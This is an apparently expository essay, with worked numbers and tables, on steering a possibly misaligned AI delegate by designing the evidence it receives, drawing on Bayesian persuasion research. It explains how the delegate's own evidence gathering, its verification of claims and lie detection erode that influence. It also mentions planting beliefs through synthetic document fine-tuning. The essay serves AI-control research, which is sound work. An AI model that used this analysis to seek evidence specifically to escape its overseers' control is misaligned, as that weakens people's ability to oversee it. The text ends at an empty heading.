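# Controlling an AI through its beliefs when it can gather its own evidence

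## What is belief-based control, and what does its guarantee assume?

Belief-based control means steering what a decision-maker does by shaping what it believes, without changing its goals or options. A principal hands a decision to a delegate and tries to steer the delegate toward the choice the principal wants. Here the delegate is usually an AI system, and it may be misaligned, meaning that its objectives differ from the principal's. The principal has reason to work through beliefs because developers cannot yet reliably rewrite an AI's objectives, and an AI barred from every risky action can do little useful work.

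Belief-based control steers an AI through the evidence that reaches it. Economists who write about misaligned AI have mostly studied other methods. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, use rewards and permissions to steer AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how to limit the damage from a hostile answer when a human asks an AI of unknown alignment for the statistics behind a decision, such as whether to recommend a heart procedure. The theory of belief-based control comes from information design, the branch of economics that studies how far one party can influence others only by choosing what information they get. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out its central model with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The example also applies to an AI delegate,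 with the same numbers.

### A worked example

A delegate has to choose a cautious or a bold plan for a task. Conditions are either risky or safe, and the delegate's prior, the probability it gives risky conditions before seeing any evidence, is 0.3. It gets a payoff of 1 for caution in risky conditions or boldness in safe ones, and 0 otherwise. If it believes with probability p that conditions are risky, caution has an expected payoff of p and boldness 1 − p, so it picks caution only when p is at least 0.5. The principal wants caution whatever the conditions.

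The principal can choose a signal but cannot change the payoffs. A signal is a source of evidence whose outcomes are correlated with the true conditions, such as a safety scan that reports either "warning" or "clear". The delegate knows how the scan works, sees the report, and uses Bayes's rule to turn its prior into a posterior, the probability it assigns after seeing the evidence.

With no scan, the delegate's belief that conditions are risky stays at 0.3, and it is always bold. A perfect scan makes it cautious on exactly the risky tasks, 30 in every 100. The principal can get more caution from a less accurate scan. Suppose the scan always gives a warning when conditions are risky, and gives a false warning with probability 3/7 when they are safe. Over 100 tasks, the 30 risky ones produce 30 warnings, and the 70 safe ones produce 30 false warnings and 40 clears. Half of the 60 warnings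 are genuine, so a warning raises the delegate's belief to 0.5, just enough to make it cautious. The delegate is now cautious on 60 tasks in 100, even though it knows that only 30 are risky.

| Signal | Posterior beliefs | Tasks with caution | Delegate's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0% | 0.7 |
| Full disclosure | 0 or 1 | 30% | 1 |
| Best for the principal | 0 or 0.5 | 60% | 0.7 |

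The delegate isn't deceived, since it knows that the principal chose this scan to get as much caution as possible and that half the warnings are false. It acts cautiously after a warning because caution is then no worse for it than boldness. The model assumes that the delegate breaks such ties in the principal's favor, but the result barely depends on this assumption. If the principal lowers the false-alarm rate from 3/7 (about 0.429) to 0.42, a warning raises the delegate's belief to about 0.505. The delegate then strictly prefers caution, and the principal still gets it 59.4% of the time.

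### Why the principal cannot get more than 60%

Posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior. In the example, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This is because the prior probability of risky conditions equals the probability of a warning times the probability of risk given a warning, plus the probability of a clear result times the probability of risk given a clear result. If a delegate expects a scan to raise its belief on average, it should already hold the higher belief.

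This limits how often the delegate can be cautious. Let x be the share of tasks on which it is cautious. Its belief is at least 0.5 on those tasks and at least 0 on the rest, so its average belief is at least 0.5x. The average must be 0.3, so x is at most 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it.

More generally, the cap is the prior divided by the threshold, as Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021) show for a two-action problem of this kind in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*. A delegate that required a belief of 0.75 before acting cautiously would be cautious at most 40% of the time. They also note that the delegate does no better under the principal's best signal than with no information, as the table's last column shows.

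In the example, the delegate is certain of the conditions when it acts against the principal's wishes, because a "clear" on a risky task would waste a chance to issue a warning. The delegate is exactly indifferent when it acts as the principal wants, because any warning more convincing than necessary could have covered a few more safe tasks. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both properties hold well beyond this example, under mild conditions.

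### What commitment means

The 60% depends on the principal committing to a signal. Before it knows the conditions, the principal fixes how the scan will behave and lets the delegate see this. It must then pass on whatever the scan reports. Bergemann and Morris (2019) stress this order of events in *Information Design* because it separates the model from ordinary talk, in which someone who already knows the truth decides what to say.

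Without the promise, the result can fail. The scan comes up clear on 40 tasks in 100, and on every one of them the principal would rather report a warning. If it can do so without penalty, it always will. A delegate that understands this ignores warnings, so its belief stays at 0.3 and it never acts cautiously.

Kamenica and Gentzkow think the commitment assumption is weaker than it looks. The law requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone. The principal may even withhold an unwelcome result, as long as the delegate knows which signal the principal ran and can verify anything the principal reports. Where commitment fails, the payoff they calculate is still the most the principal can get from any way of communicating with the same delegate.

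*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) splits the commitment assumption into three parts. The principal gathers evidence publicly, discloses all of it, and cannot fake it. The paper keeps only the ban on faking and shows that the principal can still reach its full payoff in equilibrium if two conditions hold. The principal must always be able to run at least one experiment, and the delegate must have a response that the principal likes no better than anything it gets under the best signal. In the running example, that response is boldness.

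Suppose, for example, that the principal privately runs its scan twice and shows only the more alarming report. The delegate knows this and discounts what it sees, so the scan needs a lower false-alarm rate to have the same effect. If the rate is about 24% per run, instead of the single scan's 43%, the chance of at least one false warning in two runs is again 3/7, or about 43%. A disclosed warning then raises the delegate's belief to 0.5, as before, and the delegate is again cautious 60% of the time.

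The principal can do worse in other models. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that in many natural settings, a principal gets less than its full-commitment payoff if the delegate is sufficiently unsure what kind of principal it faces. In *Credible Persuasion* (2022), the delegate can observe the overall mix of messages but not how they line up with the truth, so a principal could move warnings from one task to another undetected. A principal that wants caution everywhere gains nothing by doing this, so the 60% still holds. If the principal does care which cases get which message, its promise may be worthless, and with adverse selection (roughly, when the owners of bad goods are the keenest to sell) persuasion becomes impossible.

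The commitment assumption can therefore be weakened considerably before the guarantee fails, but all of these versions require the delegate to have some reason to take the evidence at face value.

### Designing evidence, choosing a delegate, planting a belief

A principal can get a delegate with a certain belief without using evidence. It could choose a delegate whose prior already favours that belief. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) analyse this choice using the example of a president who picks a minister partly for the minister's opinions. The principal could also plant the belief directly. With a language model, developers can attempt this through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on generated texts that treat a chosen claim as true.

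The persuasion theorem covers only the design of evidence. In theory, the alternatives look much stronger. For example, a delegate given a prior of 0.6 is cautious on every task, even without a scan. The averaging condition doesn't rule this out, because it limits how evidence can move a belief, and this prior was set without evidence.

Unlike a designed signal, a planted prior makes the delegate's beliefs inaccurate. A delegate that trusts the principal's scan believes that half of the warnings are genuine, and it would find no error if it audited a thousand past warnings, because half of them are. A delegate with a planted prior of 0.6 expects 60 risky tasks in 100, but would find 30 if it counted. Better evidence can supersede the belief that a designed signal produces without showing that it was mistaken, but it can show that a planted belief is wrong. It can also expose the prior of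 a delegate that the principal chose for that prior, if the prior is wrong. I think this difference is the main reason not to cite the theorem in support of methods it doesn't cover, and it is easy to miss when people speak loosely of controlling an AI through its beliefs.

### The assumptions, and the one that independent evidence breaks

The 60% holds under four assumptions:

- The principal is the delegate's only source of evidence.
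- The principal commits to the signal.
- Principal and delegate share a prior.
- The delegate acts once.

Independent evidence, meaning evidence from a source the principal did not design, violates the assumption of a single source. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge this problem in a footnote, where they imagine that an unexpected witness comes forward and the prosecutor must report the testimony even if it hurts the case.

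Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, analyze a case with a bank regulator and a depositor who has a private signal of accuracy q. As q rises, the range of outcomes the regulator can bring about shrinks. We can apply their method to the running example by giving the delegate a free scan of its own that is right with probability q, and letting the principal see the result before deciding what to send.

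At q = 0.8, the delegate's own scan points to risk on 38 tasks in 100. Its belief on those is about 0.63, so it is cautious without the principal's signal. On the other 62, its belief is just under 0.10, and the principal's best signal can make it cautious on about 12 of them. The delegate is therefore cautious on 50% of tasks, down from 60%. For any q above 0.7, that share is 1.3 − q, which gives 40% at an accuracy of 0.9 and 30% when the scan is perfect. Below 0.7 the principal loses nothing, because it can tailor its signal to offset whatever the delegate has seen. Assuming it can do this is generous, since a principal that has to ask the delegate what it saw can achieve even fewer outcomes.

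The commitment assumption still holds, because the principal can keep its word about its own scan however many others the delegate runs. The two can also still share a prior, although the principal may no longer know the delegate's current belief. Persuasion can work even when their priors differ. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives conditions under which a sender gains from persuasion for almost every pair of differing priors, even where it would gain nothing under a common one. Misjudging the delegate's prior is far more dangerous. If the principal designs its scan for a prior of 0.3 and the delegate's is 0.25, a warning raises the delegate's belief only to about 0.44, and the delegate is never cautious.

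The single-source assumption depends partly on the assumption that the delegate acts once. A delegate that acts repeatedly may see how its plans turn out, and those outcomes are evidence that the principal did not design. Timing causes problems even with a single source. Che and colleagues study a receiver that can stop listening and act at any moment, while evidence takes time and effort to produce and the sender cannot promise what it will show next. As the time and effort required shrink towards zero, their model has equilibria close to the full persuasion payoff, others close to complete disclosure, and one in which no persuasion happens. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, so the theory no longer predicts a single payoff.

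### Why a delegate would look for evidence

A delegate may look for evidence simply because it cares about its payoff. The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from deciding after seeing a signal instead of before. In the running example, a delegate that decides at once is bold and expects a payoff of 0.7. With a perfect scan it would expect 1, so the scan is worth 0.3 to it. The principal's preferred scan is worth nothing to the delegate.

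The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of a delegate that maximises expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, to Leonard Savage and to Hosiasson's own paper of 1931. For each plan j and each possible result k of a test, let f(j, k) be the probability of that result times the expected payoff of the plan given the result. A delegate that decides without testing has to settle on one plan for all results, and the best it can get is

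max<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> f(j, k).

A delegate that tests first can pick the best plan for each result separately, and gets

Σ<sub>k</sub> max<sub>j</sub> f(j, k).

The second quantity cannot be smaller, because choosing the same plan every time is still an option. It is larger unless a single plan is best, or tied for best, after every result. The principal's scan is an example of this exception, because boldness is best after a clear result and tied for best after a warning.

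Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion plainly false when it is stated without its conditions. Gathering the evidence must not itself lower the delegate's payoff, the delegate must update by Bayes's rule, and the act of looking must not change the things the delegate cares about. If an overseer penalises an AI agent for opening a log file, for example, the agent may do better not to open it. The theorem also concerns only the payoff the delegate itself expects, so an unlucky test can still mislead it.

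Ilinov and colleagues give the value of learning the true state in this kind of problem as 1 − max(μ, 1 − μ), where μ is the delegate's belief. This value is zero after a clear from the principal's scan and 0.5, its maximum, after a warning. The signal that produces the most caution therefore leaves the delegate, on 60 tasks in 100, at the belief where more evidence is worth most to it. Even a weak test can then reduce caution. Suppose that after each warning the delegate runs a free test that is right only 60% of the time. Its belief moves to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, its expected payoff on those tasks rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and it stays cautious on only half of them. Unless the principal designed its scan with that test in mind, caution falls from 60% of all tasks to 30%, the same as under full disclosure.

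## How much influence is left when the delegate can buy its own evidence?

A principal that expects its delegate to investigate can design its scan to allow for this. If the delegate has the free test described above, which is right 60% of the time, the principal can lower the scan's false-alarm rate until a warning raises the delegate's belief to 0.6. A contrary test result then lowers the belief only to 0.5, and the delegate stays cautious. The scan can give warnings this strong on half of all tasks, so the principal recovers most of what it lost.

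The harder case is a delegate that decides how much evidence to buy. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) adds this decision to the standard model. The principal commits to a signal, at no cost, and the delegate sees the outcome and updates its belief. The delegate may then buy any further signal it likes and update again before it acts.

### What evidence costs

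The price depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a belief is. If the delegate gives risky conditions probability p, the entropy of its belief is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy is zero when the delegate is certain and highest, at about 0.69, when p is 0.5. An investigation costs λ times the amount by which the delegate expects it to reduce entropy, so evidence is cheap when λ is small. The delegate can choose how much evidence to buy.

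At λ = 1, for example, a delegate with a belief of 0.5 would have to pay 0.69 to learn the conditions for certain, which would raise its expected payoff by only 0.5. Its best choice is instead a test that is right 73% of the time, which costs 0.11 and raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.73.

### The belief at which the delegate stops looking

The principal needs to know how convincing a warning must be before the delegate acts on it without checking. Let γ be the delegate's belief after an investigation. Choosing the better plan then has an expected payoff of max(γ, 1 − γ). For an investigation that starts from belief p, the payoff minus the cost is

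E[max(γ, 1 − γ) + λH(γ)] − λH(p).

The last term is fixed by the time the delegate decides whether to investigate. It therefore tries to make the quantity in square brackets as large as possible on average. That quantity has two equally high peaks, one on each side of 0.5. On the cautious side it equals γ + λH(γ), and its slope is 1 + λ ln((1 − γ)/γ). The slope is zero when γ/(1 − γ) = e<sup>1/λ</sup>, which puts the peak at

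q = e<sup>1/λ</sup> / (1 + e<sup>1/λ</sup>).

From here on, q stands for this belief. By symmetry, the other peak is at 1 − q. A delegate whose belief lies between the two peaks does best to buy a test that moves that belief to one of them. Beyond the peaks, more certainty isn't worth buying, so the delegate acts at once.

Under the principal's best scan, a warning now raises the belief to exactly q, and a clear result still lowers it to zero. The two beliefs must average to the prior of 0.3, so the scan can give warnings on a share 0.3/q of tasks.

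| Information cost λ | Belief after a warning (q) | False-alarm rate | Caution with the best scan | Caution with no scan | Delegate's payoff with the best scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence unaffordable | 0.50 | 43% | 60% | 0% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 16% | 41% | 7% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 6% | 34% | 24% | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.8% | 31% | 29% | 0.99 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0% | 30% | 30% | 1 |

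As λ approaches zero, the best scan approaches full disclosure. The no-scan column shows what the delegate would do if it had to find everything out for itself. The principal's influence is the gap between the two caution columns, which falls from 60 percentage points to 34 at λ = 1, 10 at λ = 0.5 and about 1 at λ = 0.25.

The delegate gains exactly what the principal loses. With this kind of scan, the delegate's only mistakes are cautious choices on safe tasks. Their share of all tasks is the caution rate minus 30%, so each percentage point of caution the principal loses adds 0.01 to the delegate's payoff. Matysková and Montes prove that, in their model, the principal never benefits when evidence becomes easier for the delegate to gather. They also show that with two states and two actions, the delegate never loses from this change, provided the principal gains from persuasion.

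The original 60% scan, however, fails whenever evidence has a finite price, because its warnings leave the delegate's belief at exactly 0.5, with no margin. At that belief, a small enough test is always worth buying, since its benefit is proportional to how far it moves the belief and its cost is proportional to the square of that distance. Half of the tests then point away from caution, and caution falls to 30%. This happens even at λ = 100, where q is only 0.5025 and a redesigned scan would still achieve 59.7%.

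### Why the delegate never investigates

With the redesigned scan, the delegate buys no evidence of its own. More generally, Matysková and Montes show that their model always has an equilibrium in which the delegate never investigates.

Suppose some outcome of the principal's signal would lead the delegate to investigate. After investigating, the delegate would hold beliefs at which it no longer wants evidence. The principal can change its signal to produce those same beliefs directly, with the same probabilities. The delegate then has no reason to investigate and takes the same actions as before. The principal's payoff is unchanged, and the delegate saves the cost of investigating.

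The principal can often do better than supply the same evidence the delegate would gather itself. At λ = 1 and with no scan, the delegate would investigate until its belief was either 0.27 or 0.73, and would be cautious on 7% of tasks. Supplying that evidence would keep caution at 7%. If the principal instead makes an all-clear result lower the belief to zero, it can warn the delegate on 41% of tasks.

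The mere threat of investigation limits the principal here. At λ = 0.5, the delegate's logs would show no investigations, just as they would if the delegate could not buy evidence, but the principal loses nearly half of the caution it could otherwise get from the delegate. So a record of no investigations is weak evidence that the delegate's ability to investigate doesn't matter.

The result depends on how hard evidence is to gather, which the model represents with λ. It assumes λ is the same at every belief, however the delegate arrived at it. Matysková and Montes construct a case in which investigation gets easier as the delegate becomes better informed, perhaps because it knows where to look or whom to ask. Giving such a delegate the evidence it would have gathered can lead it to look for more. In their example, the principal does best to provide less than that and let the delegate investigate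 on its own.

The principal's influence also depends on being able to produce any evidence it likes for free. Suppose instead that its most accurate scan is right 80% of the time, whether conditions are risky or safe. A warning then raises the delegate's belief that conditions are risky to 0.63 at most. If the delegate cannot investigate, the principal can add some false alarms and get caution on about 50% of tasks. If it can investigate, at λ = 1 it needs a belief of 0.73 before it will be cautious without checking, so it investigates after every warning, and caution falls to about 30% of tasks. To pre-empt an investigation, the principal needs evidence at least as good as what the delegate would buy, which is hard if the delegate is the better investigator.

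### When cheaper evidence leaves the delegate worse off

When the delegate has more than two actions to choose from, easy access to evidence can hurt it as well as the principal. Matysková and Montes show this with a delegate that reacts to news more strongly than the principal would like.

Suppose a delegate can move a budget down or up by one or two steps, or leave it alone. The right direction is equally likely to be down or up. The principal wants the budget moved one step in the right direction, while the delegate wants it moved two. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual move and the one it wants. With no information, the delegate leaves the budget alone.

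If the delegate cannot buy evidence, it moves two steps only when it is more than 87.5% sure of the direction. The principal therefore makes it exactly 87.5% sure, and the delegate moves one step, usually in the right direction.

Cheaper evidence makes this harder to sustain. A delegate that is 87.5% sure would now buy more evidence and often become confident enough to move two steps. To prevent that, the principal has to leave it less sure, at a belief where a one-step move is clearly better and the evidence needed to change its mind is too expensive. The paper's formulas give the following figures.

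| Information cost λ | How sure the delegate is | Delegate's expected loss | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence unaffordable | 87.5% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 84.4% | 2.25 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 79.2% | 2.67 | 0.83 |
| Below about 5.997 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

From the first row to the third, both the principal and the delegate do worse. Evidence gets easier for the delegate to gather, but it still gathers none and ends up knowing less. At λ = 6, it would prefer to give up its ability to investigate, if it could credibly do so. Just below that value, the pattern reverses. Whenever the delegate investigates, it now gathers enough evidence to justify a two-step move, and the principal can no longer keep it at one step. The principal can only make sure that the moves are in the right direction, so it discloses everything.

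If the delegate instead wants to move one step and the principal wants two, the principal discloses everything, however easily the delegate can gather its own evidence. More information reduces the delegate's mistakes about direction and never leads it to move too far.

### Tests that come in one size

A delegate often cannot buy exactly as much evidence as it wants. It may have access to only one benchmark, or to one outside expert who charges a fixed fee. In *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020) study a certifier that relies partly on what an applicant discloses and partly on its own tests. They find that the certifier may prefer to commit to a more expensive or less accurate test. The applicant may disclose less because the certifier cannot promise in advance how much it will test.

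Matysková and Montes analyze a similar case, and their method also applies to the running example. Suppose the delegate can run a single test that is right 80% of the time. If it tests and follows the result, its expected payoff is 0.8 minus the fee. It will therefore test whenever acting at once has a lower expected payoff. With no fee, it tests at any belief between 0.2 and 0.8.

The principal could prevent testing by making its warnings strong enough to raise the belief to 0.8, which would give caution on 37.5% of tasks. It does better if it lets the delegate test, because it can then exploit the errors in the delegate's test. Its best scan leaves the delegate at 0.2 on five tasks in six, and at 0.8 on the sixth. At 0.2, a test result that points to risk raises the belief to 0.5, just enough for caution. Such results come up on 32% of these tasks, and half of them are false alarms. Adding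 the tasks on which the delegate starts at 0.8 brings total caution to 43%.

| Fee for the test | Beliefs after the principal's best scan | Does the delegate test? | Caution | Delegate's payoff after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 or 0.8 | Yes, at 0.2 | 43% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 or 0.75 | Yes, at 0.25 | 42% | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0 or 0.7 | No | 43% | 0.87 |
| 0.20 | 0 or 0.6 | No | 50% | 0.80 |
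| 0.30 or more | 0 or 0.5 | No | 60% | 0.70 |

The delegate does better with a fee of 0.10 than with a free test. Above a fee of about 0.064, the principal gains more by preventing testing than by exploiting it, and preventing it takes a more informative scan. A higher fee doesn't always help the principal either, since it gets slightly less caution at a fee of 0.05 than at zero.

Both oddities arise because the test is fixed. A delegate that could repeat the test, or pay for a longer version when the result is close, would be closer to the flexible case in the earlier table, where cheaper evidence always helps the delegate in a two-action problem. Giving an AI system one fixed way of checking may therefore preserve more of the principal's influence than the test's accuracy suggests, but only while the system cannot find other ways to check.

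### Reading more is different from finding out more

In the models so far, the delegate receives the principal's evidence for free and pays for its own. Other economists study a delegate whose only source is the principal, but which must spend effort to take in what the principal discloses. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) distinguishes these models from those with "outside information", or independent evidence.

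*Persuasion under costly learning* (Wei, 2021) analyzes the two-action problem with misaligned preferences. The delegate can learn everything the principal has disclosed, or any less informative version of it, but no more. Learning still lowers its utility by λ times the reduction in entropy. Under these rules, lowering λ in the running example has the opposite effect from before.

| Information cost λ | Caution when the delegate can buy independent evidence | Caution when it can only process the principal's evidence |
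|---|---|---|
| Unaffordable | 60% | 0% |
| 1 | 41% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 41% |
| Approaching 0 | 30% | 60% |

When paying attention takes too much effort, the delegate ignores the scan and is always bold. At λ = 0.5, the principal has to make its warnings informative enough to be worth reading, and the best ones raise the delegate's belief to about 0.67. As the effort falls towards zero, the delegate will read even a barely useful report, so the principal can go back to the original 60% scan.

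Wei finds that the delegate's payoff does not always rise as its costs fall. Matysková and Montes explain that when the cost of attention is very low, the delegate processes nearly anything it receives, so the principal gives it little of value. In the running example, the delegate's payoff after costs is 0.70 at both extremes of λ and about 0.75 at λ = 0.25.

A principal may withhold evidence even when it wants the delegate to decide well. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, study such a principal, which gives no weight to the effort the delegate spends reading. Full disclosure is always best if the decision involves a single issue. With several issues, the principal may leave some information out so that the delegate pays attention to the rest. This reason for keeping a briefing short has nothing to do with controlling a misaligned delegate.

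Making an AI system a better investigator can therefore make it either easier or harder to steer. It becomes easier to steer through the files its principal supplies if it gets faster at reading them, but harder to steer if it gets better at running its own experiments or finding documents the principal didn't choose. Many improvements to a model probably have both effects, and a principal that wants to keep its influence should care more about which sources the delegate can reach than about how quickly it reads.

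### When the principal does not know what the delegate may learn

These calculations all assume that the principal knows λ, the price of the delegate's evidence. Suppose the principal aims its scan at λ = 1, so that warnings raise the belief to 0.73, but λ is actually 0.5. The delegate then investigates after each warning and overturns about a fifth of them. Caution is 33%, compared with 34% for a correctly aimed scan. In the running example, this kind of mistake can never push caution below 30%, as long as warnings raise the belief to at least 0.5 and the delegate buys evidence at the entropy price.

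The principal may also be unsure how convinced the delegate needs to be. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) prove that, with two actions and payoffs that are linear in the state, using a single signal for every type of delegate works just as well as asking the delegate to report its private information and tailoring the evidence to the answer.

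Suppose the delegate is equally likely to require a belief of 0.5 or 0.75 before it is cautious. A principal that knew the requirement could get caution on 60% of tasks in the first case and 40% in the second, an average of 50%. If it has to ask, it could offer a weak scan to delegates that say 0.5 and a strong one to delegates that say 0.75. But a delegate that needs only 0.5 gains nothing from the weak scan and something from the strong one, so it claims to need 0.75. The principal does best to give everyone the strong scan, which yields caution on 40% of tasks. Not knowing the delegate's requirement therefore lowers the average from 50% to 40%, and no way of asking the delegate can recover the difference.

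Kolotilin and colleagues find that when the state is a matter of degree and higher states favor the action the principal wants, the best signal often reveals the exact state below a cutoff and, above the cutoff, only that the state is above it. A sufficient condition is that the principal mainly wants the action taken and that the delegate's possible requirements have a log-concave density, as the normal and uniform distributions do. If every type of delegate becomes harder to persuade, the cutoff rises and the principal discloses more. Falling information costs also push toward more disclosure.

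However, the theorem doesn't cover a delegate that has its own evidence. In this model, the delegate's private information is about its preferences and is statistically independent of the state. A delegate that has already run a test has private information that is correlated with the state.

*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) studies the most extreme form of that problem. The principal has a best guess about what else the delegate will learn, but worries that the guess is wrong. The principal first finds the signals that do best against the worst possible outside source, one that can respond to the outcome of the principal's own signal. Among those, it picks the signal that does best if its guess is right.

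The original scan does very badly on the first criterion. Suppose the scan gives 30 genuine warnings over 100 tasks, and an outside source identifies just one of those 30 tasks as certainly risky. Of the scan's 59 other warnings, 29 are genuine, so the delegate's belief on those tasks falls to 0.49 and it becomes bold on them, leaving it cautious on only 1 of the 100 tasks.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A delegate that cares only about its own payoff would use an incident log that happened to confirm one real hazard in thirty, because the log raises its right choices from 30 to 31 of the 60 tasks with warnings. The entropy model rules out the problem by letting the delegate buy whatever evidence suits it best, but a real delegate has to use the sources that exist, which may be lopsided.

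Stronger warnings give more protection. The scan designed for λ = 1 produces about 30 genuine warnings and 11 false ones. An outside source would have to confirm about 19 of the genuine warnings to make the delegate ignore the rest, and the delegate would be cautious on those 19. In general, if a scan of this kind produces caution on a share s of tasks when the principal is the only source, it can guarantee caution on a share 60% − s.

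| Scan | Caution if the principal is the only source | Caution against the worst outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0% |
| Designed for λ = 1 | 41% | 19% |
| Designed for λ = 0.5 | 34% | 26% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 30% |

Every percentage point of caution above 30% lowers the guarantee by one point. Dworczak and Pavan prove that in two-state problems like this one, full disclosure is the only solution that meets their standard. They reach the same conclusion about Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example.

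That standard is severe because it puts the worst case ahead of everything else. A principal could instead weigh the two columns. They always add up to 60%, so it should disclose everything if it gives the worst case more than half the weight, and use the original scan if less. Guarding against a small, specific worry takes a much smaller change. To withstand the incident log, for example, the principal only has to lower the false-alarm rate from 43% to 40%, which leaves caution at 58%. Dworczak and Pavan report a related result by Hu and Weng, who found that the standard solution is robust when the uncertainty about outside evidence is small. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) is about uncertainty over the evidence that delegates pay to acquire, rather than evidence that simply reaches them.

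With three or more states, some influence can remain even in the worst case. Dworczak and Pavan give the example of a defendant who is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanor with probability 1/4, and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if guilt is at least 2/3 likely. The sentence after conviction rises with the probability that the crime was a felony and reaches the maximum once a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanor. The prosecutor wants the longest expected sentence.

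Suppose sentences run from 2 to 10 years. If the prosecutor is the only source, the standard solution groups some innocent defendants with the guilty and yields an average of 7.5 years. It guarantees zero years, however, because a hostile witness can undermine it in the same way as the incident log. Full disclosure yields an average of 3 years whatever the witness does. The robust solution reveals who is innocent but never separates misdemeanors from felonies. It also guarantees 3 years, and it yields 5 if no witness appears.

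The prosecutor can safely leave unclear which of the two crimes was committed, because no partial revelation about them would leave the prosecutor worse off than full disclosure. Leaving doubt between innocence and guilt is not safe, since a witness can exploit any such doubt to prevent convictions. By the same reasoning, a principal that wants an AI delegate to be cautious would have to be accurate about which tasks are risky, but might be able to stay vague about how serious the risk is.

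## What changes when the delegate can check what it is told?

The delegate in the previous section spent resources to learn about conditions in general. Checking one particular claim is often easier. An AI agent that reads "this server holds customer data" can look at the server, and from what it finds it can also learn something about whoever made the claim.

### Catching lies

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) adds a lie detector to the standard model. In the running example, suppose the principal labels each task "risky" or "safe" and commits in advance to how often each label will be false. The detector exposes each false label with probability d and never flags a true one. When a false label is exposed, the delegate learns the truth about that task, but the principal faces no other penalty.

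Without a detector, the principal falsely calls 30 of the 70 safe tasks risky, as before, and the delegate is cautious on 60% of tasks. If d rises to 0.5 and the principal doesn't react, the detector exposes 15 of the false warnings and caution falls to 45%. But a warning the detector doesn't expose is now more convincing than it needs to be, so the principal can lie more often and still be believed. It falsely calls 60 of the safe tasks risky, the detector exposes 30 of them, and the delegate is back to 60% caution and a payoff of 0.7.

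To keep this up, the principal has to mislabel a share (3/7)/(1 − d) of the safe tasks. That share reaches 100% at d = 4/7, or about 57%, and beyond this point the principal cannot fully compensate. If μ is the prior and t is the belief the delegate needs before it is cautious, the general threshold is

1 − μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ)).

The threshold equals the share of safe tasks that the principal would label honestly without a detector. A delegate that is harder to persuade already gets more honest labels without one, so it needs a better detector to gain anything. At t = 0.75, the threshold is 86%.

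| Chance of catching a lie | Safe tasks labelled risky | Risky tasks labelled safe | Caution | Delegate's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 0% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 25% | 57% | 0% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 86% | 0% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 57% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 95% | 56% | 47% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 97% | 77% | 39% | 0.91 |
| 100% | Any | Any | 30% | 1 |

Above the threshold, the principal does better by also calling risky tasks safe. At d = 0.8, calling every task risky would make the delegate cautious on 44% of them, and lying in both directions raises this to 47%. If the detector catches a false "safe", the delegate knows the task is risky and is cautious anyway. If the detector misses it, the delegate can't tell whether the label is true. The principal also truthfully calls some safe tasks safe, which the detector can never flag, and does this just often enough that an unflagged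 "safe" leaves the delegate's belief at 0.5. The delegate is then cautious after either label unless the detector has caught the principal calling a safe task risky.

A weak lie detector therefore doesn't benefit the delegate, and Min and Ederer point out that the delegate should pay for a detector only if it clears the threshold. A source that reveals the true conditions half the time, whatever the principal says, is much more useful. It would cut caution to 45%, because the principal cannot offset it by changing how often it lies. Occasional false alarms from the lie detector barely change the result. If the detector catches half of all lies but also flags 2% of true labels, caution falls to 58.8% and the delegate's payoff stays at 0.7.

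A better detector can even hurt the delegate if the principal doesn't reliably keep its commitments. Suppose the principal is bound by its announced policy only a third of the time. By Min and Ederer's formulas, the delegate's payoff rises from 0.70 to about 0.81 as the chance of catching a lie goes from zero to 36%. In this range the delegate ignores warnings, so the principal calls risky tasks safe and wants the lie to be caught. Just past 36%, the delegate starts to believe unflagged warnings, so the principal can persuade it again and the delegate's payoff drops back to 0.70.

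### Steering without lying

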